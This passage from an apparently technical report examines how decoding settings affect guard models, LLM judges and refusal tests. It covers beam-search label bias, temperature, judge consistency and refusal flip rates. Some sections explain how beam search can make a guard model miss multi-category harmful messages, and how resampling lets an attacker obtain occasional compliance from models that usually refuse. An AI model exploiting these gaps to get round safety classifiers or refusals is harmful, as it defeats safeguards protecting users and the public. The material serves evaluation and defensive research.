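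When a guard model writes a verdict and then a category, the service usually blocks or allows the message based on the verdict alone. Errors should therefore be measured on the verdict, but beam search looks for the most probable complete output, which may not contain the more probable verdict. Suppose a guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.45 and "unsafe" 0.55 for some message. The answer "safe" is complete on its own, but after "unsafe" the model names one of three categories, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

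| Complete output | Probability |
|---|---|
| safe | 0.45 |
| unsafe, category 1 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| unsafe, category 2 | 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 |
| unsafe, category 3 | 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.110 |

Greedy decoding picks "unsafe" and then category 1. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both verdicts at the first step. At the second, it compares "safe" at 0.45 with "unsafe, category 1" at 0.275, and returns "safe". Any greater width also returns "safe", because it is the most probable single output, even though the model's total probability for "unsafe" is 0.55.

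If the probabilities are accurate, "unsafe" is right 55% of the time and "safe" 45%. Beam search would be better only if the category also had to be right, because "unsafe, category 1" is right just 27.5% of the time, compared with 45% for "safe".

*Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the general mechanism, called label bias. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1, so n equally plausible continuations each receive 1/n. A search that compares complete outputs therefore favours beginnings with few plausible continuations. In the guard model, "safe" has one continuation and "unsafe" has three.

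The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let u be the probability of "unsafe", let 1 − u be the probability of "safe", and let c be the probability of the leading category after "unsafe". Greedy decoding returns "unsafe" when u is above 0.5. Beam search with a width of 2 or more does so only when u × c is greater than 1 − u, which means

u > 1/(1 + c).

In the example c is 0.5, so changing the width from 1 to 2 raises the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict from 0.50 to 0.67. If the model's probability is spread more evenly across categories and c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.83. Beam search is therefore most likely to miss harmful messages that could plausibly fit several categories. The effect would reverse in a format where "safe" was followed by one of several possible explanations and "unsafe" stood alone.

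The order of the output also matters. If the same model wrote the category first, with "none" for a safe message, the first-step probabilities would be 0.45, 0.275, 0.165 and 0.110, and greedy decoding would return "none", which has 0.45. This assumes that changing the order leaves the probabilities of the complete outputs the same, which may not be true of a real model. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues point out that the order of a classifier chain matters in practice because the probabilities are estimates and because the search is usually approximate.

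Temperature can change the result of beam search even though the search involves no random sampling. If the software applies a temperature of 0.4 before searching, the probability of "safe" falls to 0.38 and that of "unsafe, category 1" rises to 0.45, so a beam of width 2 returns "unsafe".

### Length penalties

The simplest length penalty, which averages the log-probability over the tokens, changes the verdict in this example. "Safe" has one token, so its average is the logarithm of 0.45, or −0.80. "Unsafe, category 1" has two tokens, so its average is half the logarithm of 0.275, or −0.65. The search returns "unsafe" because its average is higher.

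Whether this works depends on software details unrelated to the message, such as whether the token count includes the end token. If that token is almost certain once the answer is complete, it barely changes the log-probability but adds one to each count. The averages become −0.80/2 = −0.40 for "safe" and −1.29/3 = −0.43 for "unsafe, category 1", so the label is "safe" again. The output format also matters. Llama Guard puts the category on a second line, and if the line break is a separate, almost certain token, the longer output has four tokens including the end token. Its average rises to −0.32, and the label returns to "unsafe".

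| Scoring rule | "safe" | "unsafe, category 1" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −0.80 | −1.29 | safe |
| Average per token | −0.80 | −0.65 | unsafe |
| Average, counting the end token | −0.40 | −0.43 | safe |
| Average, counting the end token and a line break | −0.40 | −0.32 | unsafe |
| Google's rule with α = 0.6 | −0.80 | −1.18 | safe |

The last row applies Google's milder rule without counting the end token. This narrows the gap between the two outputs but leaves "safe" ahead, as does setting α = 1.

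None of these rules addresses the reason "unsafe" lost. The output "unsafe, category 1" has a low probability because the model divided the probability of "unsafe" among three categories, not because the output is longer. A penalty might happen to compensate for the division, but the right amount depends on c, which varies from message to message. Experiments on how much label length affects real classifiers come later in the report.

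### Adding up outputs with the same verdict

A more direct solution is to add the probabilities of all outputs that state the same verdict and compare the totals. In the example, the three "unsafe" outputs sum to 0.55 and "safe" has 0.45, so the verdict is "unsafe" regardless of the categories' names or lengths. If the verdict comes first and is a single token, this requires no search, because the probability of each verdict's token is already its total. The category can then be chosen from the outputs that agree with the verdict.

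When the verdict comes later or has several spellings, software can add up the probabilities of the outputs that beam search kept for each verdict, but the beam may be too narrow. With a width of 3, the search keeps "safe" and two of the "unsafe" outputs, so "safe" still leads by 0.45 to 0.44. A simple check would catch this, because the verdict is certain only if its lead is greater than the probability missing from the beam. Here the lead is 0.01 and the missing probability is 0.11, since the outputs in the beam total 0.89. With a width of 4, nothing is missing and "unsafe" leads by 0.10.

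If the model reasons before giving its verdict, a beam of any practical width would cover only a tiny share of the possible outputs, but majority voting over sampled outputs can estimate each label's total probability.

### Wide beams in machine translation

The best-known evidence that a better search can produce worse output comes from machine translation between 2017 and 2021. Researchers measured quality mainly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. A modest beam raised BLEU, for example from 20.7 at width 1 to 21.6 at width 3 in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017).

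In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested eight language pairs and found that translation quality declined beyond a certain beam width, which ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Wider beams found translations with higher model scores, but in almost all cases the translations were worse, mainly because they were too short. Dividing the scores by translation length reduced the problem and improved the best achievable quality for five of the eight pairs, but quality still fell at large widths. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name.

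*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (Shaham and Levy, 2021) later showed how severe the decline can be. On English to French translation, BLEU was 40.3 with greedy decoding, 40.8 at a width of 4, 38.7 at 80 and 11.8 at 320. For a German to English model that wrote one character at a time, and so needed many more steps per sentence, BLEU fell from 33.3 with greedy decoding to 18.1 at a width of 80 and 5.3 at 160.

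Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, investigated what would happen with a perfect search. Their method starts with the score of the translation that beam search found. It then searches all other translations depth first, abandoning any partial translation already below that score. This never discards a better translation, because each extra token can only lower the probability. They used the method to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

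| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation, in which the model ended its answer at once. Ordinary beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find these outputs. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable output for 25.8% of sentences. Dividing each output's score by its length made exact search usable and raised its BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4 on about half of the test set, but a plain beam of width 10 scored 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that such corrections often work for only one beam width unless they are retuned.

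The preference for empty output depends heavily on the length of the translation. Suppose the model gives an immediate end token a probability of 0.001 and each token of a good translation 0.8. A good translation then has a probability of 0.33 at 5 tokens but only 0.00013 at 40, and the empty translation becomes more probable at 31 tokens. A narrow beam usually discards the empty translation at the first step, when many other tokens are more probable, while a wide beam can keep it until the longer outputs have become less probable than it. Stahlberg and Byrne's results fit this explanation, since the most probable output was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

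Beam search is therefore unlikely to choose an empty answer over a label of a few tokens, because the empty answer would need a probability close to the label's. Restricting the output to allowed labels rules out the empty answer. Very wide beams also add little risk when there are few possible outputs. The guard model above has four, and its result is the same at every width from 2 upward. Beam search still favors shorter outputs, so it can favor a shorter label over a longer one, such as "safe" over "unsafe, category 1", as soon as the width goes from 1 to 2.

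The translation results are more relevant to models that reason before giving a verdict, because their outputs can be hundreds of tokens long. A search for the most probable complete output might then favour short reasoning and the verdict it tends to produce. The translation models were small systems trained for one task, so they cannot show how often this happens in current language models. In the only result so far on beam search over reasoning, however, Chen and colleagues found that it gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding on visual question answering.

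## Experiments that vary temperature

In experiments, raising the temperature makes labels less repeatable well before it changes their average accuracy. Most vary the temperature of the judge model, but a study of refusals varies the temperature of the model under test, so the response itself can change from run to run before a judge labels it.

### Agreement and consistency in judge models

Li and colleagues predicted that temperature mainly affects reproducibility. They tested this at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3, an unusually wide range, with ten random seeds at each. Their two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, decided which of two answers to a question was better or declared a tie. Of the 500 questions, 350 came from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers people had already compared. The other 150 came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and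 had no human verdicts, so GPT-5.4 supplied their reference labels.

Each judge compared answers by three methods. In pairwise comparison it received both answers together, and in reference-guided grading it also received a reference answer. In single-answer grading it scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won. Each method had two prompts, one for the verdict alone and one for a brief explanation followed by the verdict.

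The table gives results for the MT-Bench questions. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human verdict. Consistency is the share of pairs of consecutive runs that give the same verdict, so it estimates the chance that two runs agree. Format errors are outputs from which the software could not read a verdict.

| Judge and method | Prompt | T | Agreement | Consistency | Format errors |
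|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pairwise | direct | 0.01 | 61% | 98% | 0% |
| | | 1 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| | | 3 | 59% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen, pairwise | explanation first | 0.01 | 59% | 94% | 4% |
| | | 1 | 59% | 90% | 6% |
| | | 3 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| Gemma, single-answer | direct | 0.01 | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| | | 1 | 50% | 87% | 0% |
| | | 3 | 49% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemma, single-answer | explanation first | 0.01 | 48% | 94% | 0% |
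| | | 1 | 48% | 82% | 0% |
| | | 3 | 47% | 63% | 1% |

As temperature rises, consistency falls much faster than agreement. Averaged over both judges and all three methods, agreement with direct prompts fell from 57% at T = 0.01 to 55% at T = 3, while consistency fell from 98% to 81%. Agreement sometimes fell more on the MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen's single-answer grades with a direct prompt agreed with GPT-5.4 70% of the time at T = 0.01 and 64% at T = 1.

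Li and colleagues also estimated the effect of temperature with a causal model that compares temperatures of 1.5 and above with lower ones. Across judges, methods and prompts, the higher temperatures reduced agreement by 1 to 3 percentage points and consistency by 10 to 17. The causal model adds little, because the experimenters set the temperature and ran every question at every setting, so a simple difference in averages measures the same effect. The cut-off at 1.5 also puts 0.01 and 1 in the same group, so the model doesn't compare the two settings that most users choose between.

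The agreement figures at T = 3 probably overstate how useful the judges were, because the table seems to leave out unreadable outputs, which the paper's formula counts as disagreements. If the table followed the formula, Qwen's readable pairwise verdicts with an explanation first would have matched the human ones 84% of the time at T = 3 (53 out of 63) and only 61% at T = 0.01. Such a high temperature is unlikely to have improved the judge that much. The agreement score is also missing for a few items in the explanation-first condition, as it would be if all ten outputs for an item were unreadable and the table left them out. In that case, about 33% of all calls at T = 3 produced a verdict that matched the human one, compared with 57% at T = 0.01.

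Even at T = 0.01, 25% of Qwen's outputs were unreadable when it had to explain its pairwise verdicts on MMLU-Pro before giving them. Li and colleagues describe format errors at this temperature as near zero, which is true of Gemma and of direct prompts.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tested how temperature affects a judge model's numerical scores. The judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between a response's mean score and its intended level of sycophancy stayed between 0.88 and 0.89.

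This was an easy test of ranking because the responses came from the middle and the two ends of a seven-level scale. In a related check that used scores from −10 to 10, responses at the low end averaged −9.2 and those in the middle averaged 6.0, so random errors of about one point would rarely change their order. Bohacek and colleagues also averaged the five scores before computing the correlation, which removed much of the noise found in a single score.

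### How an average holds steady while items flip

Suppose a judge labels 100 items with one of two labels. It gives 80 of them the same label every time. The other 20 are borderline: the leading label has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1, and it is correct for 10 of them. Greedy decoding always picks the leading label, so it gets 10 of the borderline items right. Sampling at T = 1 also gets 10 right on average, 6 where the leading label is correct and 4 where it is wrong. However, two sampled runs disagree on an average of 48% of the borderline items, or 9.6% of the whole set.

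More generally, let p be the probability of the leading label and r the share of such items for which that label is correct. Greedy decoding has accuracy r. Sampling has accuracy rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), so the loss from sampling is

(1 − p)(2r − 1).

The loss is zero when r = 0.5, regardless of how often the labels flip. A steady average therefore suggests that the judge's leading label is correct about half the time on the items that flip.

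Gemma's single-answer grades fit this explanation. With a direct prompt, consistency fell from 98% at T = 0.01 to 87% at T = 1. If the leading verdicts had stayed the same and had always been right on the affected items, agreement with the human labels would have fallen by about four percentage points or more, but it fell by only one. People may also be divided on some of these items, in which case no verdict could match the human label much more than half the time.

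When the model's most probable label is usually right, sampling lowers average accuracy, as it did by about two percentage points on Chen and colleagues' chart questions. A guard model that catches 90% of unsafe messages may be closer to that case than to a judge that agrees with people 57% of the time, so the steady averages in judge experiments are weak evidence that sampling is harmless in a guard model.

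### Explanations before the verdict

Asking a judge for an explanation before the verdict lowered consistency in all 36 direct comparisons that Li and colleagues report. These comparisons cover two judges, three methods, two sets of questions and three temperatures. On MT-Bench, asking for the explanation first raised the average rate of disagreement between consecutive runs from about 2.5% to 6% at T = 0.01 and from about 7% to 13% at T = 1. The derivation predicts this increase if different explanations lead to different verdicts.

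The explanations did not increase the judges' agreement with humans on MT-Bench. At T = 0.01, agreement was unchanged in three of the six combinations of judge and method and fell by 2 or 3 percentage points in the other three. On MMLU-Pro, agreement for Gemma's single-answer grades rose from 56% to 64%. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, so models that reason at length before answering could behave differently.

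A content moderation study shows how much a model's verdicts can still vary at a low temperature when it reasons before deciding. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to check moderation decisions on the site. The model receives a post, the rules and a proposal to approve or remove the post. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, makes two intermediate judgements, and then decides whether the rules clearly support the proposed action, arguably support it, or don't support it.

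The researchers chose 100 contested cases, half of which had already given unstable results, and ran each one 1,000 times at each of four temperatures. In the table, a case is unstable if the verdict was "not supported" in more than 10% but less than 90% of its runs.

| Temperature | Unstable cases out of 100 | Share of verdicts that supported the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 71.1% |
| 0.3 | 49 | 71.3% |
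| 0.7 | 51 | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | 57 | 73.0% |

Reducing the temperature tenfold barely changes the average, and 44 of the 57 unstable cases remain unstable. A one-token verdict with two options would be this unstable at T = 0.1 only if its probability at T = 1 were between about 0.45 and 0.55. Even among contested cases, 44 out of 100 are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. A better explanation is that the model reaches the verdict by different routes and may be confident in its verdict at the end of each.

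O'Herlihy and Català also emphasise that the recorded actions never changed at T = 0.1, with 84,000 approvals and 16,000 removals, although in half of the cases no single verdict appeared in at least 80% of the runs. They conclude that unstable reasoning is separate from unstable action. But the model they reran receives the action as an input and doesn't choose it. Repeating 84 approvals and 16 removals 1,000 times gives exactly these totals, so the stability may come from the design. The experiment doesn't show that a model choosing between approval and removal would be equally stable.

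They also argue that ambiguous rules cause more of the variation than sampling noise does. As evidence, they report that a confidence score varied about 1.6 times as much in the previously unstable cases as in the stable ones at T = 0.1, and 1.5 times as much at T = 1. This supports the claim that some cases are persistently harder than others, but it doesn't rule out sampling as a cause. Sampling can change a verdict only when more than one verdict has an appreciable probability, and ambiguous rules make that more likely.

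The average was just as steady on ordinary cases. In a random sample of about 26,000 decisions, the model labeled 92.3% defensible at T = 0.1 and 92.7% at T = 1.

### Refusals that change from run to run

When a safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model's temperature affects the responses that the judge has to label. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this effect in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models responded to 876 harmful requests from the standard collections AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The figures below come from the October 2026 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

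Larsen summarises each request with a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = max(n(refuse), n(partial), n(comply)) / N,

where each n is the number of responses with that label and N is the total, here 20. A request for copyrighted text that produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones has an index of 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Because the index measures only repeatability, a model that complied all 20 times would also score a perfect 1.

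The table gives flip rates over the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, and much of the increase occurs by T = 0.3. Over all 20 runs, which combine the four temperatures, flip rates range from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3.

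Many of these flips involve the partial help category. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across all 20 runs is 24.9% with three labels. With two labels, it falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Copyright requests were much less stable than the others. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword. The 112 copyright requests had a mean index of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. The mean was 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm. Larsen suggests that the instability reflects model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Small models may also recall the text incorrectly, in which case the judge's label would depend on whether it counts a wrong passage as compliance.

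The exact category figures warrant caution because Larsen does not say which model and judge they come from. The copyright, hacking and misinformation categories together imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest overall figure in the paper is 14.3% of 876, or about 125. The totals could be consistent if some requests belong to more than one category, but Larsen does not say whether they can.

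Occasional compliance matters because an attacker can ask more than once. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. Among these, an attacker would expect to need two attempts for the median combination. A test with one response per request would record many of them as refusals.

### What remains at temperature 0

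Flips still occur with greedy decoding in these experiments. Small numerical differences between runs can change the output even at T = 0, but some of the flips that Larsen measured came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It ran at its provider's default temperature of 1, so it could give different labels to identical responses.

Larsen checked for this by finding requests whose five greedy responses were identical to the last character. Llama 3.1 8B had 643 of these, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one. Qwen 2.5 7B had 154, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9, or 5.8%. At least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0 were therefore judge noise. If the same rate applied to all 876 requests, judge noise alone would produce about 51 flips. This extrapolation is rough because responses that vary may be easier or harder to label than identical ones.

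Llama 3.1 70B, used as a second judge with greedy decoding, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models over all 20 runs fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop is an imperfect estimate of judge noise, because the responses the judges disagree on are often borderline, and removing them also removes real changes in the models' behaviour.

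Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judge models at temperatures 1 and 0. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times at T = 1 and 10 times at T = 0. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely than in an ordinary evaluation. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one, so the table calls it the minority share.

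| Judge | Mean minority share at T = 1 | Mean minority share at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At T = 0, GPT-4.1-mini's answers still varied on 7 of the 29 questions. The minority share on those questions must have averaged about 33%, and it reached 50% on one. Yagubyan attributes the variation to small computational differences in the provider's system.

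The order of the answers may also explain the variation at T = 0. The main experiment shuffled the order between runs, and the test at T = 0 repeated the same comparison. A deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would then pick different texts in different runs. With ten random orders, its minority share would average 38%, close to the 33% observed. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer from one particular model, so it is unclear whether Yagubyan recorded winners by position or by text. Recording by position would instead make a judge that always preferred the same text appear to flip. A test with a fixed order would separate these effects from real variation at T = 0.

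### How many runs are enough

Larsen estimated how often a small number of runs gives the same label as the majority of all available runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and five seeds per temperature, the results were:

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one run per request with greedy decoding, three at a low temperature, and more at higher temperatures. For results that combine all four temperatures, Larsen recommends ten runs, which matched the majority of 20 runs 97.8% of the time.

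These figures overstate reliability because each run is compared with a majority vote that includes it. Suppose a response has two possible labels and the leading one has probability 0.6. A fresh run returns the leading label 60% of the time, but a run picked from a set of five matches that set's majority 70% of the time on average, because the majority depends partly on chance. The bias is largest for borderline requests, which also need the most runs.

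Yagubyan uses a more stable reference, the majority label from 50 runs. At T = 1, a single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Averaged over all questions, three runs were enough for about 90% agreement and 11 for 95%. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. As Yagubyan also suggests, an evaluator could therefore save effort by running every item a few times and then repeating only those whose labels vary.

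### Where the experiments conflict

Some studies appear to conflict because they measure instability differently. Suppose an item has two possible labels and the model gives the leading one with probability 0.9. Yagubyan's minority share is then 10%, the chance that two runs disagree is 18%, and the chance of seeing both labels in five runs is 41%. Yagubyan's 13% for pairwise verdicts at T = 1 and Larsen's 19% for refusals therefore don't show that refusals are less stable. If anything, they suggest that refusals are more stable, although the items also differ.

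The results differ more clearly on how much a low temperature helps. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's pairwise verdicts were almost perfectly consistent at T = 0.01 with a direct prompt, but 44 of the 100 moderation cases remained unstable at T = 0.1. The moderation model reasoned before giving its verdict, and O'Herlihy and Català selected cases that were likely to vary. Both differences should increase instability, but no experiment changes one while holding the other fixed, so their relative importance is unknown.

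The evidence on averages is also mixed. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Wei and colleagues found only small effects on judges between T = 0 and T = 0.7, with accuracy and consistency highest at 0.1. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. The paper's label counts imply a rate of roughly 6% across all temperatures. Larsen suggests that the responses at T = 1 may have been less coherent and so less helpful to someone with a harmful request. If so, a higher temperature made the models look safer on average even though it made them less predictable on individual requests.

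The recommendations conflict too. Larsen favours low temperatures for safety-critical uses, and Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at T = 0 with the answers in random order. Li and colleagues argue that high temperatures are essential when a judge needs to reason more deeply, and they suggest that a majority vote over high-temperature runs may be more robust than one low-temperature run. They support the claim about depth with a few sample explanations and don't report a test of the vote. Their results give little reason to expect a single verdict to be more accurate at high temperature. In the 24 combinations of judge, method, prompt and question set, raising T from 0.01 to 1 never increased agreement by more than one percentage point, and it lowered agreement by as much as six.

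Larsen's advice about low temperatures applies to someone who controls the deployed model, but Miller's objection still holds for an evaluator whose model will run at T = 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, testing with greedy decoding would have shown a flip rate of 5.1% instead of 23.6%.

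## Experiments that vary beam width or the label readout

Researchers have tested beam width in classification far less than temperature, and few of the tests use current language models. In existing tests, beam width has no measurable effect on one-word answers and a small to moderate effect on long lists of labels. There is more evidence on label readouts. Changing the readout usually has little effect on average accuracy but strongly affects how well a model's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

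### Beam width for single answers and lists of labels

The most direct test is a side experiment in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to stop models from describing things that are not in an image. Yin, Chen and colleagues tested their method under several decoding settings and also ran the unmodified model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, under each one. On four yes-or-no parts of the MME benchmark, greedy decoding and beam search with a width of 2 had identical scores on every part, for a total of 604.99 out of 800. Top-p sampling (p = 0.7, T = 0.5) scored 612.22. On MMVP, a test of fine visual detail, greedy decoding scored 30.3%, beam search 29.7% and sampling 32.3%.

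The derivation predicts the tie on MME, where answers are one word. Sampling's small lead may be noise, since the paper gives no measure of spread. Its main results also list a much lower score for the unmodified model, 565.33, without explaining the gap. Each part of MME has 60 questions about 30 images, so a single run can only score multiples of 1.67 on it. The lower baseline includes a score of 175.67, which isn't a multiple of 1.67, so that baseline is probably an average over several sampled runs. If so, sampling settings mattered far more than beam width.

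Beam search can help more when a model writes a list of labels than when it writes just one. *An Exploration of Encoder-Decoder Approaches to Multi-Label Classification* (2023) cites advice from the developers of T5, an early text-to-text model, to use greedy decoding for single labels and a beam width of 4 for long outputs. *Cluster-Guided Label Generation in Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2023) measured small gains with a model that writes a list of labels chosen from thousands. Across four scores, the best beam width beat greedy decoding by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and a width of 10 was never better than a width of 5.

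*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer effect of beam width in a system that is not a language model. One network estimates the probability of each label separately, and a second then decides the labels one at a time, taking the earlier decisions into account. One of the datasets has 174 labels for each song, such as genre and instruments. Among beam widths from 1 to 64, a width of 1 was clearly worse than the rest, results levelled off near 4, and a width of 10 almost matched exact search.

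A wider beam can also make labels less accurate if training has adapted the model to a narrow one. *Learning as Search Optimization* (2009) trained a model to divide sentences into labelled phrases, using beam search during training. When trained and run with a beam width of 1, the model had an F-score of 93.9 (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity). Running the same model with a width of 5 lowered the score to 90.5.

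The closest test on current language models comes from Cook and Song, who used eleven open models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. They compared greedy decoding, restricted to the allowed labels, with computing the full probability of every allowed label. The second method finds the same label as a beam wide enough to keep them all. When the models wrote labels as plain text, no model's mean accuracy differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the two methods, although many labels shared their first tokens. When the models wrote labels in JSON, a structured data format, the second method was sometimes less accurate. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 69.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 22.8% to 11.0% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

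One result suggests that beam search can still help. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to write better output in a fixed format. Its three tasks included sorting scientific papers by domain and area. When both used greedy decoding, the trained models beat the untrained ones on every task. But the trained models with greedy decoding matched or beat the untrained models with beam search on only two tasks. On the third, beam search must therefore have improved on greedy decoding for the untrained models.

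### Beam search over reasoning

The evidence conflicts on whether beam search improves reasoning. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions from the reasoning benchmark MR-BEN. Beam search gave no benefit at any width when it ranked partial solutions by perplexity, a measure computed from the model's own token probabilities. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps ranked them instead, much wider beams were useful.

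Their explanation is that a wider search gives bad candidates more chances to receive a high score by luck. Suppose a correct path is better than the wrong ones by Δ, and each score contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The largest of n noise terms is roughly σ√(2 ln n), so the luckiest wrong path catches up with the correct one when n is about

exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

Fewer than two wrong paths are enough if Δ equals σ, but it takes about 90 if Δ is three times σ. This rough calculation has the same form as Dalal and colleagues' result that the largest useful beam width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)².

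*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on detecting lies. On RLTD, a dataset of courtroom testimony, the models had a higher F-score when they gave only the label than when they also gave reasoning, and no beam width raised the score with reasoning to that level. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that beam search over the reasoning raised accuracy on visual questions. The three studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which result to expect from a judge model that reasons.

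### Beam candidates as a measure of uncertainty

Beam search returns several outputs with their probabilities, and the outputs ranked below the top one can show how uncertain the model is. *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* (2022) applied this idea to a task in which a model marks phrases as, for example, events or countries. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) developed it for language models that give short answers.

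They define the uncertainty of an answer as the average difference between it and everything else the model might have said:

U = Σ P(y) × (1 − s(y, y*)),

where y* is the chosen answer, the sum runs over all possible outputs y, and s measures similarity from 0 to 1. If s is 1 for the same label and 0 for a different one, U is simply the model's total probability for the other labels.

The usual estimate of U draws M samples and averages their differences from y*. This is wasteful when answers are short, because the same output comes up repeatedly. With ten samples from Gemma 3 4B on the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, 30% to 50% of the shortest outputs were duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues instead take the M distinct outputs from beam search and weight each by its probability, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

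Suppose a classifier has two labels with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A beam of width 2 contains both, so it gives the uncertainty of the leading label as exactly 0.3. An estimate from ten samples is 0.3 on average, with a standard error of 0.14.

When the beam misses some outputs, its estimate is biased. Let m be the total probability of the outputs in the beam. Let d₁ be the average difference from y* inside the beam and d₂ the average outside it. The squared error of the beam estimate is (1 − m)²(d₁ − d₂)², while sampling has an expected squared error of σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the difference for a single output. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that the beam estimate is certain to be better if

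m > 1 − 1/(2√M),

which is 0.842 for M = 10. In their test, 22.7% of TriviaQA questions met this condition.

The condition is too weak to guarantee that the beam estimate is more accurate than sampling. It replaces σ with its largest possible value, 1/2, but sampling is more accurate when σ is smaller. Suppose ten beam outputs have a total probability of 0.9 and all agree with y*, while every other output disagrees. The true uncertainty is 0.1 and the beam estimate is 0, so its squared error is 0.01. Sampling has a lower expected squared error, 0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009. Since σ² is at least m(1 − m)(d₁ − d₂)², the condition m > M/(M + 1) is sufficient, which means m > 0.909 for M = 10. With a short list of allowed labels, a beam can hold all of them and this problem does not arise.

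The reported experimental gains don't depend on this proof. Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam candidates gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than sampling on six question-answering datasets, two of them multiple-choice. They did not test text classification.

### Which readouts separate right labels from wrong ones

Cook and Song's main experiment compares readouts by whether a user can tell which labels to trust. They measure this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three correct labels have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and one wrong label has 0.7, AUROC is 2/3. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct labels above wrong ones.

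The five datasets cover banking queries, requests to a virtual assistant, newsgroup topics, film reviews and fact-checking. None of the models reasoned before answering. The averages below leave out the two weakest models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
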